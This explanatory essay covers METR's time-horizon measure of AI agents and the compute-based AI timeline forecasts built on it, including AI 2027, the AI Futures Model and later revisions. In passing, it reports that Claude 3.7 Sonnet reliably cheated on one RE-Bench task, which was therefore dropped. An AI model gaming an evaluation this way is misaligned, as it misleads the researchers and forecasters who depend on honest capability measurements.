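In METR's first results, announced in March 2025, horizons ranged from a couple of seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR added that the best agents still could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's.

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to estimate when AI would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often become useful to a company after about that long. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 brought the date forward to around 2027. They warned that the interval left out most of the real uncertainty, because they had calculated it by assuming the trend would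 not change and the results would carry over to other work.

Horizons have since risen much faster than the seven-month trend implied:

| Model | Release year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | about 1 hour |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
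| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with David Rein of METR. These numbers come from different versions of the task suite, so small differences between neighboring models mean little. Even a single model can have several published horizons. For OpenAI's o3, tdo gives 92 minutes, but the revised version of METR's paper gives 110 minutes.

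By early 2026 METR was running short of tasks long enough to test the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. METR had enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, in a version called TH1.1, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that only 31 of these took eight hours or more, and that METR had measured human times for just five of those.

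On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. They are unreliable because almost all the tasks in the suite are shorter than 16 hours. If a model had a 16-hour horizon and its success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, it would complete 64% of eight-hour tasks and 91% of one-hour tasks. To find the length at which it succeeded half the time, METR would have to rely on a handful of very long tasks, most of them with estimated lengths.

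Under these conditions, statistical details also start to matter. METR had made a mistake with regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

The graph had other gaps. As of May, METR had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warned readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Claude Mythos Preview was the last model on that version of the graph.

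### The November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses a new set of tasks called TH2. It includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as Newsroom America reports, and some that are more open-ended and test a model's judgment. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, the update's main results are that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks leading models can do doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

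These figures fit well with the earlier measurement of GPT-5. Going from 137 minutes to a 40-hour week takes 4.1 doublings, or about 15 months at 3.6 months each. METR published the update a little over 15 months after measuring GPT-5. The agreement is only rough, because the tasks changed in between and "about a working week" is imprecise.

The update's full title ends with the claim that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and one reason is the time people need to attempt long tasks. On METR's earlier suites, about four people typically attempted each task. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours, so the 2,529 hours METR collected for the entire original suite would cover only about 16 such tasks. Many of the attempts would also fail and add nothing to the measured time. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are therefore estimates.

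This weakens the measure where forecasters most want to use it. In 2025, most task lengths came from people who had done the work. A measurement of one working week in late 2026 depends much more on how well experts can guess how long such work would take.

### Why forecasters like the measure

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, which depends on how hard the questions are. Kwa and colleagues point out that researchers often select questions because current models get them wrong. A 30% score on such a benchmark is hard to relate to anything outside it. Task length in working hours is easier to interpret, and Cotra considers METR's approach "the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive". Nguyen and Fithian find a precedent in the Lexile Framework for reading, which connects an abstract ability score to an outside scale.

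The familiar unit also helps in writing a scenario. A writer can fairly easily imagine how a company might use an agent that can do a month of a programmer's work, but would find it much harder to imagine how the company might use one with 100 times the effective compute. However, readers may picture a month of any employee's work, while METR's tasks are mostly in software and require little background knowledge. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours.

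There is good evidence that the time a task takes humans tracks how hard it is for an AI, at least over the whole range of task lengths. In the original study, the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. Different models also tended to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73, so it makes sense to place tasks on a single scale of difficulty. METR attributes the difficulty of longer tasks to agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than with the knowledge or skills for any one step.

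Task length also puts models of very different ability on one scale. Ordinary benchmarks quickly stop being useful, because nearly all early models score close to zero and nearly all later ones close to 100%. GPT-2 and o3 are hard to compare on any single test of this kind, but METR could plot both on its graph.

The lower end of this scale is somewhat improvised. GPT-2 could not run in METR's scaffold, so METR assigned it zeros on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. This was a safe assumption because the much stronger GPT-3 actually scored zero, and removing the zeros barely changed the results. The original suite also had few tasks between the short SWAA items and the HCAST tasks of four minutes or more, so METR could not measure horizons well in that range.

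Task length's strongest advantage over compute is that it captures improvements from any source. METR's researchers read failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from a year later. GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with only 2 of 32 for o1, even though o1 was failing at harder tasks. Better recovery from mistakes is the sort of gain that Aschenbrenner called unhobbling and could not express in orders of magnitude, but it lengthens the horizon that METR measures.

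The trend in task length doesn't show forecasters what is causing it. Kwa and colleagues discuss several forces that could change the trend. Training models to act as agents may have given a one-time boost, and limits on compute could slow growth. On the other hand, they thought AI would probably start to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up growth. METR's latest measurements are in that range. Extending the trend therefore means making an assumption about how these forces will balance.

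Many forecasters have accepted task length as a measure of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes the measure's influence, quotes the AI Futures Project as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### Slope and level

Kwa and colleagues use o1 to show how much more a long-range forecast depends on the doubling time (the slope of the trend) than on the horizon it starts from (the level). If a model's horizon is h today and doubles every d months, the time until it reaches a target H is:

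time = d × log₂(H/h)

A month of 167 working hours is about 257 times o1's 39-minute horizon, or eight doublings. If the horizon doubles every 218 days, close to the main estimate of 207, a model with a one-month horizon would come about 4.8 years after o1.

If METR had overestimated o1's horizon by a factor of two, one more doubling would be needed, which would add 218 days, or 0.6 years. Even a tenfold overestimate would add only 3.3 doublings, or about two years. But if the doubling time were twice as long, the eight doublings would take 4.8 years longer.

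Later measurements suggest they were right to worry more about the slope. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about 14 months after o1. With a 218-day doubling time, the best horizon would have been around two and a half hours by then, but METR measured about 12 hours. Even the bottom of its wide confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was about twice the projection. The two measurements come from different versions of the task suite, but no plausible error in o1's starting level would have made a 218-day doubling time a good forecast for both models.

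But this argument depends on the target being far away, and a one-month horizon is now close. It is only about two doublings from a 40-hour horizon, which would take a little over seven months if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. Doubling the doubling time would add another seven months to that forecast, and halving the starting level would add 3.6 months. An error in the level now matters about half as much as an equal error in the slope, compared with an eighth as much for a forecaster starting from o1. Near-term forecasts therefore now depend significantly on whether METR's experts have correctly guessed the length of week-long tasks. Their guesses also affect the slope, because an error that grows steadily with task length would change the doubling time.

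## How the AI 2027 scenario used both measures

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 as it trains a series of models called Agent-0 to Agent-4. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a Superhuman Coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The coder speeds up AI research so much that by the end of that year OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The scenario uses compute to set the size of OpenBrain's models and of its AI workforce. Task length appears mainly in a separate forecast, published alongside the story, of when a real company might build a Superhuman Coder.

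### OpenBrain's compute

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) started from the world's supply of AI chips and worked down to one company's training runs. The world had about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025, and Dean expected 100 million by December 2027, or growth of about 2.25x a year. He expected better chips to contribute 1.35x a year and higher production 1.65x. Chip factories had ample spare capacity, so he expected production to depend on high-bandwidth memory and on advanced packaging, the step that connects a chip to its memory.

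Dean also expected the leading company's share of the world's AI compute to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20% three years later, which is growth of about 1.5x a year. With the world's compute growing 2.25x a year, the company's compute grows 3.4x a year, or 0.53 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner had used almost the same rate, half an order of magnitude a year, for training runs alone.

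The size of each training run follows by multiplication. OpenBrain trains Agent-1 from July 2025 to February 2026, when the world has about 18 million H100-equivalents. OpenBrain uses 9% of them and devotes 40% of its share to training, which makes about 650,000. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 30% of that speed for eight months, or 21 million seconds, the total is:

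650,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 2.1 × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

| Model | Training period | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | OOMs above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 10²⁷ | 50 | 1.7 |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 200 | 2.3 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| Agent-3 | March – August 2027 | 10²⁸ more | 1,500 | 3.2 |
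| Agent-4 | August – December 2027 | 10²⁸ more | 2,000 | 3.3 |

The story in *AI 2027* uses GPT-4 as its reference point for training compute. OpenBrain's new data centers can train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, which the text describes as a thousand times more than GPT-4. By the scenario's own figure for GPT-4, 10²⁸ FLOP is 500 times more, and only Agent-2 reaches a thousand.

Training compute matters much less in the story after Agent-2. It only doubles by the end of 2027, while AI raises the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research from 4 times the human rate to 2,000 times. From then on, compute determines how many AI researchers the company can run and how many experiments they can do. In Dean's projections, OpenBrain uses 6% of its chips to run 300,000 copies in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of the year. Experiments take 35% of its compute by then, up from 4% in 2024.

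These later figures are not independent evidence for the story. Dean describes his estimates of chip production and ownership as informed, but his division of compute within the company as a best guess. That division also assumes the rapid progress that the story depicts.

### Dating the Superhuman Coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a Superhuman Coder partly by an amount of compute. A company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers. Each agent must do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

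The forecasters' first method, time-horizon extension, projects METR's trend until AI agents can handle long enough tasks. They gave a range for most of the parameters, then sampled from these ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of dates. The table shows their middle estimates, with 80% intervals in parentheses.

| Parameter | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
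| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Horizon required | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 to 4,000 hours) |
| Chance that doublings get faster / stay constant / get slower | 45% / 45% / 10% | 40% / 50% / 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |
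| Effect of a Superhuman Coder on algorithmic progress | 8.5x (2.5 to 40) | 5.5x (2 to 20) |

The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise between METR's seven-month trend and the faster growth of 2024 and 2025. The required horizons are measured in working time, at 2,000 hours a year. Lifland thought an AI that could do six-month projects at a real company would probably be good enough. He raised the requirement from six months to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks have clearer feedback than real work and the people METR timed were often new to the code. On problems in METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code.

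Jurkovic's middle values make a convenient example. One and a half months is about 250 working hours, or 1,000 times the starting horizon of 15 minutes. Ten doublings multiply the horizon by 1,024, so it needs almost exactly ten. With a constant doubling time, they take:

10 × 4.5 = 45 months

If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, they take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 29 months

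Lifland and Jurkovic next adjusted for AI speeding up AI research. They assumed that algorithms and compute each supply half of AI progress. If a Superhuman Coder makes algorithmic progress 5.5 times as fast, overall progress becomes (1 + 5.5)/2 = 3.25 times as fast. Weaker AI systems provide some of this speedup earlier. If AI already makes algorithmic progress 10% faster at the start, and this gain grows exponentially to 450% by the time the Superhuman Coder arrives, the whole path takes about 70% as long as it would at the 2024 rate of progress.

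| Step | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Ten doublings | 45.0 months | 29.3 months |
| Add 4 months for speed and cost | 49.0 | 33.3 |
| Allow for AI speeding up research | 34.5 | 23.4 |
| Subtract 1.2 months for the internal lead | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| Arrival, counting from March 2025 | December 2027 | January 2027 |

The scenario's date of March 2027 falls between the two results. Without the research speedup from AI helping to build its successors, those results would be March 2029 and November 2027, so the early date depends heavily on that speedup.

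The forecast also depends on whether doublings get faster, which other forecasters dispute. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, even an infinite number would take 45 months (4.5/0.1). Under that assumption, the horizon required for a Superhuman Coder has little effect on the forecast date. Lifland's estimate of that horizon, ten years, is about 80 times Jurkovic's estimate of a month and a half, a difference of 6.3 doublings. These would add 28 months at a constant doubling time but less than 8 if doublings keep getting shorter.

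In the full simulation, Lifland's median date was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2033. After allowing for influences outside their models, such as geopolitics and the economy, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. The year in the scenario's title was therefore one of the most likely years in their models, but earlier than either forecaster's overall median.

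### From a saturated benchmark to real work

Lifland gave more weight to the second method, benchmarks and gaps. He and Jurkovic started with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks that METR also included in its time-horizon suite, and asked what an AI that had mastered them would still be unable to do at an AI company. They used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because models could succeed at it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

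The AI 2027 forecast counted the benchmark as saturated at an average score of 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6, from an agent that could make several attempts and keep the best one. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

The forecasters then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, an AI would need to close each remaining gap. Each milestone includes the earlier ones. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also gave estimates.

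| Gap | New ability required | Lifland (months) | Jurkovic (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long software projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work across more than 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
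| Specialization | The exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums somewhat understate the forecasters' median totals, because most of the estimates have a long tail of high values. The model then shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up research, and lengthens it if the work continues past about 2028, to allow for an expected slowdown in the growth of compute and the number of researchers. The resulting medians were December 2028 for Lifland, October 2027 for Jurkovic and January 2032 for FutureSearch.

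Task length is still the largest gap for Lifland and Jurkovic, at 42% and 49% of their sums. For FutureSearch it is only 17%, and the lack of feedback matters more. Jurkovic partly based the feedback estimate on METR's data, which showed AI performance on messier tasks lagging behind performance on cleaner ones by 15 months for tasks under an hour and 7 months for longer ones. Most of the other gaps rest on looser judgments, but a critic can dispute them one at a time, whereas the first method combines all such difficulties in Lifland's increase from six months to ten years.

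### Corrections to the forecast

Lifland revised both models in May 2025, a month after publication. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model.

The largest change was to account for diminishing returns to research. Researchers find the easier improvements first, so the same effort yields less later. The original version left this out, so an AI that doubled the speed of research also doubled the rate of progress for as long as it was in use. Correcting this added 13 months to the time-horizon forecast and 8 to the other. Lifland also made faster doublings less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones, which added another 5 months to the time-horizon forecast.

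In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up algorithmic progress before the Superhuman Coder arrived. If the speedup rose from 1.1x to 8.5x, they intended it to be 1.87x at the halfway point, but their program used 3.06x. They estimate that the error made the median arrival date about nine months earlier. In the worked example with constant doublings, the error would move arrival from December 2027 to July 2027.

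These corrections all changed how the model converted help from AI into faster progress, and none involved METR's measurements. A forecaster who agreed with every time horizon on METR's graph could therefore still have been more than a year too early. The AI Futures Project later replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model.

### Did task length displace compute?

The 2027 date is older than METR's graph. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls writing the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was then 2027. Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at most things except work requiring many steps. Companies had done little training on such work, and he suspected that a few more orders of magnitude of that training might be enough. His argument concerned task length as well as compute, but he had no measurements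 of task length to support it.

METR announced its results only weeks before the scenario appeared. Kokotajlo has said that the scenario was nearly finished by then and that the graph did not cause the authors' timelines. His median had moved later, to 2028, by publication, mostly for other reasons, and he felt slightly relieved when he saw METR's trend. Lifland's median for AGI had been in the mid-2030s a year before publication, but working on the timelines forecast moved it up to about 2031.

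Lifland's account of how the team worked also gives compute the larger role in the story. Dean did much of the compute forecast early, and the writers used its numbers in the text. Most of the timelines forecast came later, when changing the date of the Superhuman Coder would have meant rewriting much of the plot, so it served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. A separate forecast of progress after the Superhuman Coder influenced the plot more, because it helped the team space out the later milestones.

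Readers could easily get the impression that the scenario relied heavily on METR's results. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post about the forecast, begins with METR's graph and explains each adjustment to it. It then jokes that the group chose the scenario's name after its simulations and "some other stuff" had all peaked in 2027. The LessWrong post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* treated the scenario as the main example of people reading too much into METR's results. Its author later added a note that two or so of the scenario's writers had corrected this, and in 2026 added another conceding that the post's skepticism looked wrong.

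In *AI 2027*, task length gave the authors a public argument for a date that had rested largely on Kokotajlo's judgment, and compute continued to set the size of OpenBrain's models and workforce. A later scenario, Europe 2031, has its own *Compute Forecast*, which draws heavily on Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027* in projecting global computing power.

*The case for AGI by 2030* (Todd, 2025), an article for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, also used both measures. Todd multiplied 4x yearly growth in training compute by a 3x yearly gain from better algorithms to get 12x yearly growth in effective compute. At that rate, a company could train a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute (5.5 orders of magnitude) by around 2028, repeating the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He then used METR's trend to suggest that, in practice, such progress might mean agents that could do several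 weeks of software work by the end of 2028.

The October 2026 version, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, keeps both calculations and adds trends in revenue and in how much AI speeds up programmers. It now forecasts that AI will complete month-long tasks in 2028, even at 80% reliability.

### How the scenario has fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they added that newer data put the figure at about 75%.

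| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speedup of AI research from AI | 1.5x by early 2026 | Behind the predicted pace |
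| Compute | Dean's projections | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The overall percentage depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66% in February, while taking each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the second approach less informative.

The score for research speedup is especially uncertain. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said the scenario had started from too high an estimate for early 2025, because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By the end of 2025, the group's estimate had only reached the level it had assumed for the start of the year. The low score is therefore partly due to a wrong starting point rather than slow growth.

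Time horizons grew only 0.66 times as fast as a graph published by the group implied, but the graph's curve had been drawn incorrectly. The graph therefore made the forecast look much too aggressive, although horizons were keeping pace with the underlying model. They have since grown a little more slowly than the model's central doubling time implied. 80,000 Hours gives an 80% horizon of about three hours for September 2026, up from 15 minutes 18 months earlier. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every five months.

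The scenario seems to have been right about how many chips a leading company would have, but wrong about how much of that compute would go into a single model. In his forecast of company compute, Dean estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and growth of 3.4x would have brought it to about 1.6 million a year later. Epoch AI's estimate, based on OpenAI's power capacity, is 1.7 million. In the scenario, OpenBrain finishes Agent-1, with four times the compute of Agent-0, in February. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess that month was that no company had yet done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, though they were very unsure.

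At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's rise from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. At the July figure of 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow, and adjusting for this moved their February dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

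## Models in which compute growth drives task-length growth

Some forecasters model AI progress as the result of added compute and better methods, and use task length to measure how far AI has come and how far it still has to go. With these models, they can predict what would happen if companies could no longer add chips as quickly, which they couldn't do by extending a trend line through past task lengths. The predictions are useful as long as the models describe the link between compute and task length correctly.

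The simplest link is a power law, in which the time horizon H is proportional to effective compute E raised to a fixed power k:

H ∝ E^k

To find k, a forecaster divides the yearly growth of the horizon, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), by the yearly growth of effective compute, also in OOMs. If effective compute grows by one OOM a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, METR's long-run trend of 3.3x a year (0.52 OOMs) gives a k of about 0.5, so a tenfold longer horizon takes about 100 times the effective compute. If horizons instead grow 10x a year, k is 1, and a tenfold longer horizon takes ten times the effective compute.

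The years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 fit the lower value of k better. Effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 OOMs on Aschenbrenner's figures while the horizon rose by about 2 OOMs, so k was between 0.35 and 0.46. Horizons have grown much faster since 2024. Either each OOM of effective compute now increases task length more than it used to, or companies have been gaining effective compute faster than one OOM a year.

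### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025 with the post *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To qualify, the AI must be able to run on 5% of the company's compute.

Older models also estimated how much effective compute advanced AI would need, but they based the figure on the human brain. Cotra's 2020 report did this and arrived at a median of 2050. The AI Futures Model keeps the idea of a compute requirement and uses METR's time horizons to set it. The calculation runs as follows:

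1. The model multiplies a company's training compute by its software efficiency to get effective compute.
2. It estimates how effective compute would grow if only humans did the research. This converts METR's trend of horizons over time into a trend of horizons against effective compute.
3. The forecaster chooses the horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model extends the trend to that horizon and reads off the effective compute required.
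4. A separate curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. It reaches 100% at the Automated Coder's requirement and matches the forecaster's estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.
5. Automated coding lets the company run more experiments, up to the limits of its computing power. Better experiments raise software efficiency, which raises effective compute and automates more coding.

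The model uses time horizons only to set the requirement in the third step. Once that is set, the date depends on how fast compute, staff and software efficiency grow. The model's developers have said they could have set the requirement in other ways, including the comparison with the brain, and would have liked to do so as a check if they had had time.

Software efficiency, S, follows an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

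growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

When β is above zero, each improvement takes more effort than the last, so progress slows if a company keeps its research effort constant. Research effort combines coding labor, compute for experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In most of the model's simulations, better software contributes more to progress toward AGI than additional training compute does.

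The AI Futures Model defines effective compute more broadly than Aschenbrenner's essay does, as the training compute that a company would need to match a system's performance using present-day methods. It therefore includes gains from tools and step-by-step reasoning, which Aschenbrenner put under unhobbling. This solves the problem of adding them up, but it makes the theory hard to test on past data, because a forecaster can always explain unexpectedly fast horizon growth by concluding that software efficiency rose. The theory is easier to test on future data, since it implies that horizons will grow more slowly if growth in compute and research effort slows.

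Forecasters have to guess the horizon required for an Automated Coder, and their guesses differ greatly. In December, Kokotajlo's median was three years of human work at 80% reliability, while Lifland's was more than a century. Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, objected in the post's comments that either figure was "complete overkill" for automating most coding. He also questioned what a three-year horizon would mean, because people on projects that long get feedback from managers and keep learning about their work. Kokotajlo agreed that more than a century was too much. A colleague defended the high figure on the grounds that it allows for the unwritten knowledge that real engineers need and METR's tasks don't require.

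### Why the forecasts moved later

With Lifland's parameters, the model's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2085, to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's parameters gave 2029, and he added a year for caution. He wrote that he was "quite nervous" about relying so much on METR's trend, though he knew of no better single source of evidence.

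These dates were well beyond those in *AI 2027*. To compare the two models directly, the group calculated when each would produce a Superhuman Coder using Lifland's middle estimates. The earlier time-horizon model gave January 2027 and the new one December 2031. The difference of about five years had four causes:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
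| Less help from AI before the Superhuman Coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included as a limit on research | 1 year |

Two of the five years come directly from compute. In the earlier model, algorithmic progress depended only on research labor, so a company with thousands of AI coders could make progress as fast as they could write code. In the new model, the coders also need chips to test their ideas. The two years for AI assistance come largely from the diminishing returns that the first version omitted, and partly from the programming error that Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed.

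METR's measurements had little to do with the delay. The 80% horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland's old parameters implied, but that accounted for only 0.6 years of it. A forecaster could have drawn the same horizon graph in April and December 2025 and still moved the expected date by four years by changing assumptions about how compute and AI labor affect research.

### The April 2026 revision

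Three months later, new horizon data moved the forecasts back toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) switched to METR's newer task set, TH1.1, and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The new models had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024, so both forecasters shortened their estimates of the present doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

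| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Present doubling time, Kokotajlo | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| Present doubling time, Lifland | 5.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 80% horizon required, Kokotajlo | 3 years | 1 year |
| Median date for an Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Median date for an Automated Coder, Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

The starting dates in the table are slightly earlier than the 2030 and mid-2032 that the two gave in December.

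A simplified calculation shows how horizon data can change a compute-based forecast. Suppose the best AI has an 80% horizon of one hour and effective compute grows by one OOM a year. With Kokotajlo's old parameters, the horizon has to reach three work years of 2,000 hours each, which is growth of 6,000 times, or 3.8 OOMs. At a 5.5-month doubling time, the horizon grows 0.66 OOMs for each OOM of effective compute, so an Automated Coder needs about 5.8 more OOMs of effective compute. With the new parameters, the horizon has to reach one work year, which is growth of 2,000 times, or 3.3 OOMs. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows 0.9 OOMs for each OOM of effective compute, so the requirement falls to about 3.7 OOMs.

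The company's compute follows the same path in both cases, but the Automated Coder arrives about two years sooner. Three-quarters of the change comes from the doubling time and the rest from the lower requirement. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about a year and a half. His full model also includes research speedups and doublings that get easier, which already shorten the time to the Automated Coder, so the two changes save less time.

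The forecast therefore depends on what caused the faster doublings. If ordinary growth in effective compute now lengthens horizons more than it used to, the lower requirement is correct. But if the extra growth came from a change that companies can make only once, the model extrapolates a temporary boost until the Automated Coder arrives.

### A version without time horizons

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model by Kwa that avoids this difficulty by leaving out task length. The model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa wrote it partly because changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

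His model links effective compute directly to f, the share of AI research and development that AI can do:

f = σ(v × (ln E − ln E½))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses to fit time horizons. E½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the work, and v sets how quickly the share rises after that. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. If 1/v is 3, effective compute has to grow by a factor of e³, or about 20, to raise the share from 50% to 73%. Going from 50% to 99% takes about 6 orders of magnitude.

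Kwa assumes that a company's compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and that software efficiency was improving 5x a year in January 2026. Multiplied together, these give 13x, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, a year. If AI could already do half of the work in January 2026, the top of Kwa's range, and the pace stayed the same, it would reach 99% about five and a half years later, in mid-2031. In the full model, automation speeds up research and diminishing returns slow it down, and the median is 2032.

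A forecast based on compute can therefore point to the early 2030s without using METR's graph. This supports the AI Futures Model only modestly, because Kwa calls the inputs "basically educated guesses" and spent about 15 hours on the project, and because the two models share much of their structure. Kwa's results are most sensitive to diminishing returns and to v, which is no easier to measure than the horizon an Automated Coder would need.

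### What a compute slowdown would do

If compute drives horizons, slower growth in compute should lengthen the doubling time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) concluded in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons.

Their derivation starts with two assumptions. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Algorithms improve according to the same kind of equation as in the AI Futures Model, except that the only input is X, the compute a company uses for experiments:

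growth rate of A = constant × X^λ / A^β

The parameter λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A improves so fast that A^β outgrows X^λ, progress slows. If A improves too slowly, progress speeds up. The growth rate therefore settles where the two grow equally fast:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of X

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this takes only months when compute is growing as fast as it is now. They also assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of the company's research compute, so C and X grow at the same rate. Under the power law, the horizon then grows as follows:

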